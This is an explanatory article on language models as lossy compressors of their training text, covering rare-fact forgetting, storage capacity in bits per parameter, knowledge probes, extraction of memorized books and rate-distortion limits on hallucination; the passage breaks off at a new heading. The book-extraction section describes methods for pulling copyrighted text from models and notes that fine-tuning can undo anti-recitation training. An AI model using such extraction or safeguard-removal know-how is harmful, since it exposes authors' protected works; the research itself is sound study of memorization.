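The decoder restores the sentence exactly when it has all 18.4 bits of correction, but if it gets random bits instead, it writes a different sentence, such as "Edda Lorne was born on 2 October 1947". The new sentence is still grammatical because the probabilities already encode the grammar. Whatever the random bits are, "on" is followed by a number, then a month and a year.

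Random bits damage the two halves of the sentence differently. The first 4 bits choose the wording, so different bits might produce "Edda Lorne is a painter" or "Edda Lorne (born 14 March 1931)". The last 14.4 bits choose the date from 31 × 12 × 60 = 22,320 dates that the model treats as equally likely (including a few that don't exist, such as 31 June), and only one of them is right.

The weights may hold part of the answer. If other documents mention that she started school in the late 1930s, the weights may narrow the year to a single decade. That leaves 3,720 candidates, and a random draw will almost always give a wrong date in the right decade. For a very famous person, the model might give the correct day, month and year a probability of 99 per cent each. The date needs only about 0.04 bits of correction, and random bits used in place of the correction produce the right date 97 per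 cent of the time.

In this example, as in the pattern Chiang described, the gist survives and a plausible substitute replaces the lost detail. Because the probabilities in the table are assumptions, the example explains how a false date would arise if the weights lacked the true one, but it cannot establish how often real errors have that cause.

### Fortnow's frozen concentrate

In a February 2023 blog post, Lance Fortnow objected to the blurry JPEG comparison because decompression serves a different purpose in a language model. A JPEG decoder is meant to rebuild one particular picture, so any difference is an error. A language model does not have to rebuild the existing Wikipedia article on a subject, because many other articles would be as good or better. Fortnow compares training to making frozen orange juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness from human writing and generation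 adds new randomness, just as the manufacturer removes the water and the customer later adds different water.

In Computational Complexity, he connects this to the Kolmogorov structure function. Take a text x and a program p that describes a set of m texts, one of which is x. Picking x out of the set takes log₂ m bits. The best programs satisfy

|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

where |p| is the length of the program. This is a two-part code that uses a set instead of a list of probabilities. When the total is this short, x is a typical member of the set, and any other member chosen at random is a text of the same kind. An ideal ChatGPT, in Fortnow's account, would pick a random article from the set.

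Pan and colleagues use a version with probabilities:

h_X(α) = the smallest value of −log₂ P_M(X) among models M that take at most α bits to describe

h_X(α) is the length of the shortest possible data part when the model's size is at most α. A string in three segments illustrates the function's shape. One segment alternates 0 and 1, another has a 1 inserted at every prime-numbered position, and the last is random. A very small model captures the alternation, and the data part shrinks sharply. It shrinks sharply again once the model is large enough to contain a program that generates primes. After that, every bit added to the model removes only one bit from the data part, because the model can only memorise the random segment.

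The smallest model that brings the total down to K(X) is called the minimum sufficient statistic. It holds all the regularities and none of the noise. Pan and colleagues count the exact phrasing of a fact as noise unless the phrasing is so widely quoted that it becomes a regularity itself.

Fortnow's account works well for wording. If a model writes "came into the world on" where the original had "was born on", a JPEG-style comparison would record an error, but no reader would. The account works less well for Edda Lorne's birthday. Her date appears only once, so moving it into the program makes the program 14.4 bits longer and the data part 14.4 bits shorter. The total stays the same, and the smallest program leaves the date out. The set this program describes contains articles about her with every plausible birth date, nearly all of them false.

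If the date appeared in ten separate documents, storing it once could save over 100 bits, so it would belong in the program. Whether a fact counts as structure or noise under the structure function therefore depends on how often it recurs, not on whether it is true. Fortnow blames the mistakes of generative AI on the difficulty of finding the ideal program, which no algorithm can do in general, but even the ideal program would get one-off facts wrong.

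The first commenter on the post defended Chiang by defining the "original picture" as the knowledge and English grammar in the training data, not a copy of its bytes. By that definition, "came into the world on" loses nothing, while the date 2 October 1947 is a real loss, which matches how people judge the two sentences.

The reply also has a weakness, because it depends on "a sufficiently low bar on decompression accuracy". If the bar is low enough, any program that writes English is a lossy copy of the web. The comparison explains something only if we specify which facts the model should reproduce and how often. Training doesn't supply that standard. Cross-entropy loss weights a bit of wording the same as a bit of a birth date, so a model can learn a common phrase ahead of a rare fact because the phrase saves more bits across the whole text.

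Fortnow's objection therefore refutes the comparison as a description of how models handle wording, but not as an explanation of factual errors. To explain those errors, we can treat the original as a collection of facts and ask which of them the weights hold.

### Why common patterns come before rare facts

Pan and colleagues, at Tsinghua and Beihang universities, built a mathematical model of how text arises and worked out what a good compressor would learn from that text. In their syntax-knowledge model, every sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a piece of syntax. For example, the fact that Alice was born on 1 January 2000 could be expressed with the template "[Subject] was born on [Date]" or "[Subject] entered the world on [Date]".

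The number of templates is fixed, but the stock of knowledge grows as the text gets longer. To generate it, they use the Pitman-Yor Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter a restaurant one at a time and each either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. A table stands for a cluster of knowledge, and each customer for one sentence that draws on it. The nth customer joins a table that already has N_k people with probability

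(N_k − α) / (n − 1 + β)

and starts a new table with probability (β + αK) / (n − 1 + β), where K is the number of occupied tables. The parameters α and β control how readily new tables appear.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 1, and ten customers sit at three tables of six, three and one. The eleventh joins the table of six with probability 5.5/11, or 50 per cent, the table of three with probability of about 23 per cent, the table of one with about 5 per cent, and a new table with about 23 per cent. Busy tables attract more customers, while new tables keep appearing. In the long run, a few pieces of knowledge account for much of the text and a very large number come up rarely, as in real writing.

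Pan and colleagues then prove a limit on how many bits per sentence the best possible learner wastes on average over N sentences. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it has the form

A / N^(1−α) + B / N

The A term represents knowledge and the B term represents syntax. If α is 0.5, a hundred times more text divides the syntax term by 100 but the knowledge term only by 10. Every sentence provides examples of grammar, but only a few mention any particular person. The team trained small models and tracked the loss separately for common and rare knowledge. The loss first fell for all groups together, which the team attributes to learning syntax, and then fell sooner for common facts than for rare ones.

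### Facts below the threshold

More text cannot help a model that has run out of room. For this case, Pan and colleagues treat learning as the allocation of a limited memory. Cluster i comes up with probability p_i and receives m_i bits of memory, and D_i(m_i) is the number of bits still wasted each time it comes up. The best allocation makes

Σ p_i × D_i(m_i)

as small as possible while the total memory stays within the capacity C.

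A small example shows why this creates a threshold. Suppose four facts occur 8, 4, 2 and 1 times. Each fact starts with one bit of waste per occurrence, and each bit of memory given to a fact halves its waste. The first bit of memory given to the most common fact reduces waste by 4 bits. A second bit for that fact reduces it by 2, as does the first bit for the next fact. The first bit for the fact that occurs twice reduces it by only 1. The best allocation of three bits of memory is therefore 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the best allocation of six is 3, 2, 1 and 0. With more memory, rarer facts get some too, but at each memory size, facts below a certain frequency get none.

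Repeating the training on the same text, however many times, doesn't change this result. A second pass doubles the counts to 16, 8, 4 and 2, but the order of priority stays the same, and a fact is still left out if the memory is better used for others. The proof assumes a model that divides its memory perfectly, so the result needed an experimental test.

The researchers generated profiles of 400,000 fictional people. Each profile gave a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city, and the researchers used 50 templates for stating each kind of information. Some people appeared far more often than others, following a power law. The training text contained 1.45 billion tokens, and the main runs went through it four times. The models had between 3.4 million and 253 million parameters. After pretraining, the researchers trained them to answer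 questions using half of the question-and-answer examples and tested them on the other half.

A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave false answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times in its training text, no matter how many times it was trained on that text. Larger models had lower thresholds. A fact can therefore appear hundreds of times and still be missing from the weights if enough other facts appear more often.

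The researchers also ran a version in which everyone appeared equally often, so no person's facts had priority. Accuracy on most attributes stayed close to zero until the model reached a critical size, and then rose quickly. The exception was the employer's city, on which even the smallest models scored about 7 per cent because they answered New York by default, and New York was the correct answer about 7 per cent of the time. These models had kept the overall distribution of cities but not the link between a city and a person.

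Teaching a full model new facts can also make it less accurate on old ones. In another experiment, the team trained models to between 50 and 120 per cent of their estimated capacity and then taught them about new people, while mixing in most of the earlier training data. All the models learned the new facts perfectly. The table gives their accuracy on the old facts afterwards.

| How the new facts were taught | 50% full | 90% full | 100% full | 120% full |
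|---|---|---|---|---|
| As questions and answers | 100.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 78.5 |
| As ordinary text, like the pretraining data | 99.6 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the question format did more harm because learning the format also used some of the model's capacity. A model trained to 120 per cent of its capacity had probably never learned some of the old facts, so forgetting may not explain the whole shortfall.

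To check the results on real text, the researchers trained models of the same design on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about little-known subjects. Small models failed on rare subjects, and the larger a model was, the rarer the subjects it could answer questions about. This evidence is weaker than that from the synthetic experiment because the researchers used a popularity score instead of counting how often each fact appeared in the training text.

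These experiments are good evidence that limited capacity removes rare facts first, as the compression explanation requires. In the synthetic data, they also link false answers to facts that the model had no room for. The number 508 does not apply to commercial assistants, because the largest model tested is about 30 times smaller than the smaller Apertus model and every fact in the experiment was an arbitrary link between a name and an attribute. Pan and colleagues also list other causes of fabrication that their experiments were not designed to measure, including errors in the training data and later training on unfamiliar facts.

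### The information bottleneck

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Conklin and colleagues study lossy compression inside a model as it processes text. At each layer, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The team measured how much information these activations contain about the text so far and about the text to come.

Their theory is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two co-authors introduced in 2000. Call the input X, the activations Z and the text to be predicted Y. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that the activations carry about the input, and I(Y;Z) is the number they carry about what follows. The best compression makes this quantity as small as possible:

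I(X;Z) − β × I(Y;Z)

The number β sets how much prediction counts relative to brevity. If β is close to zero, the best solution gives every input the same representation. If β is very large, the representation keeps everything about X that helps to predict Y. For example, whether a sentence began with "she" or "he" hardly affects what follows "was born on 14", so a good compression could drop that difference.

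Under optimal compression, every bit a model retains about the input is also a bit about what follows. Conklin and colleagues therefore measure how close a model is to optimal compression by the ratio I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z), which is the information its activations (Z) carry about what follows (Y) divided by the information they carry about the input (X). The ratio approaches 1 at this limit, though the exact limit for real text may be stricter. The researchers estimate both quantities from how widely the activations spread in different directions, using 10,000 passages from C4, a large crawl of the web. They claim only to compare models on the same sample, not to measure the true amounts of information.

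OLMo2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved during training, followed the path the theory predicts. At first, its activations carried more and more information about the text to come. Around the time the training loss levelled off, they began to lose information about the input, and the ratio moved towards the limit. This slow compression took up most of pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The 1-billion version completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted away from the limit, which suggests that a model needs a certain size to compress such varied text well.

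The two-phase theory was already controversial. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the information bottleneck to deep learning in 2015, and in 2017 Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv reported both phases in small networks that recognised handwritten digits. In 2019 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that the compression phase can depend on which non-linear function a network uses. That year, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues also found that networks can perform well on new data without compressing. The OLMo2 results extend the two-phase pattern to large language models, but they do not establish that compression causes good performance.

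Conklin and colleagues also examined the average scores of 47 models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the compression ratio, but only 0.08 with information about the upcoming text alone.

The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with what they call preference information. They gave each model 10,000 samples from a data set that marks one of two responses to a prompt as preferred and the other as rejected, then estimated how much the model's activations revealed about which was which. A high value means the model represents the preferred and rejected responses differently. This may well matter for performance, but it concerns which information a model keeps, not how closely the model approaches optimal compression. A correlation across existing models also cannot rule out a common cause,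 such as better training data.

These measurements don't test whether lost detail causes fabrication. Activations are temporary and describe the passage the model is reading, while the weights hold what it learned in training. How much of a passage's exact wording the activations keep therefore doesn't show whether the weights contain Edda Lorne's birth date. The estimates also average over thousands of passages and identify each context by at most four tokens, so learning or losing one person's birth date would hardly change them.

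## How much factual detail a model can hold

Experiments by Pan and colleagues showed that when a model runs out of storage capacity, it loses the rarest facts first. How far this affects commercial models depends on how much their weights can store. Researchers measure storage in bits per parameter, which is the information a model has demonstrably stored divided by its number of parameters. The measurements range from about 0.8 to 3.8 bits, although a parameter usually takes up 16 bits on disk.

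### Storing invented biographies

To measure storage, researchers need to know how much information the training text contains, and for real text nobody knows this exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained models on invented people. A program gave each person one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study, 263 employers and two pronouns, all at random. The employer determined the city where the person worked, so that city added no information. In the same order, these choices take:

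16.04 + 7.64 + 8.23 + 6.64 + 8.04 + 1 = 47.59 bits per person

The details of ten million people therefore come to about 476 million bits, not counting their names. The program put these details into English sentences, with 50 templates for each kind of detail, so the same biography almost never appeared twice in training. A model that always gives the right university must have stored all 8.23 bits of that choice, while one that only narrows the choice down has stored fewer. The researchers used a model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it could have stored.

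When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, regardless of wording, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models of many sizes and three common designs. With 100 appearances, models of the GPT-2 design stored only 1 bit per parameter. After further training on questions, the models could also answer questions about the people described in the facts, so they had learned more than strings of words. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

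At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. How much a model stores also depends on its training data, and real training text contains a great deal that isn't worth storing. In another experiment, seven out of every eight training tokens were junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful material than they did without the junk. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, they stored 1.3 times less. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

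### Storing random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used text with no meaning at all. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. No general skill helps to predict random tokens, so a trained model can compress these strings only if it has stored something about them:

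bits stored = 704 × number of strings − total surprisal under the trained model

The number of bits stored rose with the number of training strings, then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25.1 million bits, enough to hold some 36,000 strings completely. That is 3.65 bits per parameter, and the average across models was 3.51. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only to 3.83. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to use the weights.

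Measuring memorization of real text requires a further step, because a model can predict much of a sentence from its general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues subtracted what general knowledge can predict by comparing each model with a reference model trained on much more text. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the model being tested, the 40 bits saved count as memorization of that passage.

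Models trained on a small amount of text memorized nearly all of it. As the information in the training text approached a model's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse. Once the text exceeded that capacity, those predictions improved quickly, while the memorization of individual passages declined. One theory is that a model with no room to store each passage separately has to rely on patterns that many passages share. This fits the idea that the weights retain the gist of the training text but not all of its detail.

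### Why the measurements differ

Song and Ye (2026) adapted the random-data method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and found that models stored much less, 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained the models to predict a random label from four random tokens, and each label carries about 6.8 bits. The table compares the main results.

| Study | Material | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
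| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 appearances of each fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 appearances of each fact | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token strings | 1 million steps, 2,048 strings each | 3.5 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | At most 5,000 passes | 0.785 |

Repetition probably explains part of the difference. In the experiments on random strings, a model with a training set of 36,000 strings would train on each one about 57,000 times. The biographies also require more than reciting text, since the model has to connect a name with a university across 50 different phrasings. The method counts only the details, not whatever the model stores about the phrasing.

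Song and Ye's models were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Training used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both discourage memorizing individual examples. Song and Ye's figure therefore describes one training set-up, and they caution that it isn't an upper limit for the design. For a large model, 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter is a reasonable range for what the weights could hold under favourable conditions.

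### A sum for an 8-billion-parameter model

The smaller Apertus model has 8 billion parameters. It could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter, and 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter.

By the earlier estimate, the model's 15 trillion training tokens would take up roughly 4.4 terabytes if compressed with its own predictions. That is 35 trillion bits, or about 2.3 per token. It is about 1,200 times what the weights could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter, and about 2,200 times what they could hold at 2 bits. The uncompressed size would give a misleading ratio of nearly 17,000.

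The 35 trillion bits are probably an overestimate, because web pages repeat one another and a better model would compress them further. But even if the real figure were a tenth as large, the text would contain 120 times as much information as the weights could hold. The same calculation applies to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Using the 35-trillion-bit estimate, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold less than 1 per cent of the information in the text.

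Most of that information is in the choice of words, which matters little for factual accuracy. Facts take up far less space. At 2 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold the details of about 336 million of the invented people, if it stored nothing else and their names took no room. So the arithmetic shows that the weights must lose most of the text, but not that they must lose any particular fact. Researchers have to test real models to find out which facts they hold.

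### Questions of increasing obscurity

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first published in April 2026 and later revised, did this with 1,400 questions. Many ask what year a museum, journal or bridge was founded or opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li took 557 of the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all of it.

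Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six models of increasing capability, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li later removed 89 ambiguous questions, which left 1,311.

Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). The gain was largest in the fourth tier, at about 30 points per tenfold increase. It was only 7 points in the first tier, because even small models answered most of those questions, and 2 points in the seventh, because hardly any model could answer the questions there. Larger models can therefore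 answer more questions about rarely mentioned facts.

This regularity results partly from the design. Each open model that Li used to define a tier is between 4 and 15 times larger than the one before, and every tier counts equally, so each large step up in size should add roughly one more tier of correct answers. But scores on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, also tracked size closely, with an R-squared of 0.90, although they were available for only ten models.

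For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token (R-squared 0.67 against 0.41). This suggests that facts are spread across all the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments also support this. Their model with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters per token, yet an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much.

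A model may lack some facts even about a famous subject. Li compared how often models could give a thing's name and its founding year. For things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right year only 47 per cent. For things with articles in at most five editions, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Thousands of texts may name a famous bridge while few of them include the year it opened. Li concludes that each fact must itself be mentioned often enough for a model to hold it, though the study uses Wikipedia and citation data as proxies instead of counting mentions in the training text.

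### Skills shrink, arbitrary facts do not

Small models have improved quickly on many tests. Another research team reported the "Densing Law", a trend in which the capability of language models per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge followed this trend, scores on Li's questions would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

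At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month, compared with 0.03 points on SimpleQA.

Li explains the contrast by distinguishing skills from arbitrary facts. A skill is a procedure that covers many cases. A model that has learned how to add doesn't need to store the answers to separate sums, and better training may produce a procedure that takes up fewer parameters. The founding year of a university does not follow from anything else. General knowledge might narrow it to the roughly 500 years between 1500 and 2025, but choosing one of those years still takes about 9 bits. Better training can reduce the space that skills and grammar need, leaving more for facts, but it cannot reduce those 9 bits.

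This argument sets a minimum on how much storage each fact needs, but it doesn't limit how much each parameter can hold. A 16-bit parameter that stores 2 or 3 bits could in principle store more, and the experiment with marked text shows that training methods can change how many useful facts a model stores. The flat trend shows that developers have not been increasing the number of obscure facts stored in models of a given size, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

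Two bloggers, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), reran the first version's analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. The flat trend held in all their checks, including separate adjustments for each developer, but Li's estimates of undisclosed model sizes did not hold up. The code had raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise, and about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not yet give reliable sizes, and added that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days.

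The revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The range generally extends about threefold in either direction, so the score gives only a rough idea of a model's size.

Refusals also distort the scores, because a model gets no points for declining to answer, even if its weights hold the fact. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 per cent, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent. Sonnet 4 may hold just as many facts, so a low score from a model that often refuses is weak evidence that it holds fewer.

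### The same wrong answer from related models

Li also compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to questions in the fifth and sixth tiers. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to share weights, gave the same wrong answer to 56 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. For pairs of models from different companies, the typical figure was zero. Li had the models choose the most likely token at each step, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so the wrong answers came mainly from the weights.

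If models fill gaps with whatever their weights make most likely, different models should give some of the same wrong answers. They would also do so if they had learned the same mistake from their training text, so matching answers do not establish that the detail was lost. Some comparisons also rest on very few questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 38 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, but there were only 21 such questions.

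### Books that models can reproduce

Chiang wrote that nobody could find an exact passage by searching a lossy copy of the web. This is a fair description of language models for most text, but some can reproduce long passages word for word, and in a few cases whole books.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters throughout the book and counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

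That threshold of 0.1 per cent is very high for 50 exact tokens in a row. At the 2.3 bits per token assumed for Apertus, a 50-token passage takes about 115 bits to encode, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion trillion. A probability of 0.1 per cent corresponds to only 10 bits. As a check, the researchers ran the test on books published after the models' training. In one such novel, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

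Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, but it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table shows how much of two other books is in passages that a model would continue correctly at least 1 per cent of the time.

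| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on both books. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model the first few words, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it continue from its own output 50 tokens at a time. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Beyond that, they only inserted a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and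 colleagues (2025) rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in a similar way from its first 500 tokens.

*The Great Gatsby* would take up about a millionth of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. The novel has 270,870 characters. At 0.73 bits per character, the best rate for new fiction in the tests by Tan and colleagues, it contains about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. The model could hold a great many books, but less than 1 per cent of the information in its training text.

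Repetition in the training data seems to determine much of what a model memorizes. Ma and colleagues found that models reproduced popular books more successfully, probably because copies and quotations of them appear many times in the training data. Models from several companies had memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their training text and used enough of it, their models continued training passages correctly no more often than passages they had never seen.

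Repetition explains only part of what a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba memorized 4 and 6 per cent. The developers' choices of data and training may account for the difference.

These measurements can also miss text that the weights hold. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced passages covering about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80 per cent with prompts of 800 tokens. Requiring an exact match also excludes near-verbatim copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 70B had no chance of reproducing exactly under the paper's settings. The model had an 86 per cent chance of producing a version with at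 most five small edits, a slight loss that a reader might never notice.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, treat the extraction of a work from a model as evidence that the weights encode it in some form, though not the way a database stores a file. Courts have disagreed about whether this amounts to a copy. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data.

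Commercial assistants are harder to test, because post-training can teach a model not to recite text that its weights still hold. Ma and colleagues found that further training could undo this protection in Llama 3.1 by changing only a tiny fraction of the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.6 per cent of *1984* nearly word for word, and Grok 3 9.6 per cent. When the researchers tried to extract *Beloved* from Grok 3, it produced 26,454 words, none of which counted as a match.

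## Why a full memory gives confident wrong answers

Limited capacity explains why a model might not store Edda Lorne's birth date, but not why it would confidently state a wrong one. In the earlier example, the model treated 22,320 dates as equally likely. A spread this flat is a sign of ignorance, and a model could learn to answer "I don't know" whenever it occurs. If training only erased rare facts, developers could easily prevent fabrications about them.

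Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that a small memory naturally leads to forgetting, so earlier compression accounts still have to explain why models so often produce confident falsehoods. They propose that a model short of memory cannot keep an accurate record of which statements it knows to be true. A simpler problem, in which a learner has to answer every question, shows the effect of lost detail alone.

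### Facts never seen and facts stored too coarsely

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a lower limit on the error rate of any learner with a limited memory. There are N possible questions, and each has one of K answers, drawn at random, so no answer gives a clue to any other. The learner sees the answers to M of the questions, keeps at most B bits about them, and then has to answer a question picked at random from all N. Its error rate satisfies

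error ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The first term covers the facts the learner saw. The memory has B/M bits for each of them, and δ(B/M) is the lowest error rate possible with that many bits. The second term covers questions whose answers the learner never saw. The learner can only guess at these, and with ten possible answers a guess is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

The value of δ comes from the rate-distortion function, which gives the fewest bits per fact that keep the share of wrong answers down to D. For K equally likely answers, it is

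R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D × log₂(K − 1)

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability D.

The formula follows from counting the possible lists of answers. If each of M facts has K possible answers, there are K^M lists, so telling them all apart takes log₂ K bits per fact. If a share D of the answers may be wrong, one stored list can represent every true list that differs from it in that share of places. Recording which places differ would take h(D) bits per fact, and recording the right answers there would take another D × log₂(K − 1). A lossy memory saves both amounts. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, and accepting 10 per cent errors reduces this to 2.54. Accepting 90 per cent errors reduces it to zero, because random guessing has the same error rate.

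Wang and colleagues complete the proof by noting that answers produced from B bits of memory cannot carry more than B bits of information about the facts. The error rate on seen facts is therefore at least the value of D at which R(D) equals B/M.

If K is 10 and B is 160 bits, the memory can hold about 48 facts without error, since 160 / 3.32 is 48.2. The next table gives the calculated error rates for 5,000 possible questions.

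| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 27.5% | 88.8% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

A learner makes hardly any errors when it sees two more facts than it can store, but when it sees ten times as many as it can store, most of its answers about those facts are wrong. The overall error still falls, because even a vague memory of a fact is slightly better than a guess. A learner that stored 48 facts exactly and guessed the rest would get about 543 of the 5,000 questions right, while one that spread its 160 bits over all 5,000 facts could get about 845 right. Storing every fact coarsely is therefore better than storing a few exactly, if every question needs an answer and every right answer counts equally.

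### Teaching invented facts to language models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing language models. They paired randomly generated names with digits from 0 to 9, taught a model between 512 and 28,672 of these pairs in two phrasings each, and then asked it for the digits. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. An adapter's rank determines how many weights it adds, so the researchers used it as a rough stand-in for memory. The table gives the error rates of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the pairs it had been taught.

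| Pairs taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the smaller adapters had learned almost nothing usable from the largest set. At rank 16, error rates also rose for two larger Qwen3 models and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, reaching between 29 and 43 per cent on 8,192 pairs. The DeepSeek model's error rate on names it had never been taught stayed near 90 per cent throughout.

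The error rate depended more on the number of independent facts than on the number of questions. In one comparison, the error rate was 44.7 per cent for 8,192 questions with independent answers. It was 9.1 per cent for the same number of questions when each group of ten depended on a single fact.

These results fit the idea that storing too many facts makes all of them unreliable, but the errors rose faster than a fixed memory requires. By the rate-distortion formula, an error rate of 11.8 per cent on 2,048 pairs means that the rank-4 adapter held at least 5,000 bits about them. A learner with 5,000 bits could keep its error rate to about 54 per cent on 8,192 pairs and 73 per cent on 28,672, but the adapter's error rates were 70 and 88 per cent. Its answers about the largest set required fewer than 100 bits of stored information.

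A memory that only fills up would not lose most of what it could hold. The new pairs may have interfered with one another, or training may have failed to find a good way to store so many. Wang and colleagues say their limit does not cover interference, and warn against treating an adapter's rank as a number of bits. The test therefore shows that overloading an adapter makes taught facts unreliable, but not that the adapter had run out of room.

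The scoring also counted every response other than a digit as wrong. A model that admitted ignorance would have gained nothing by it.

### The cost of knowing which facts are stored

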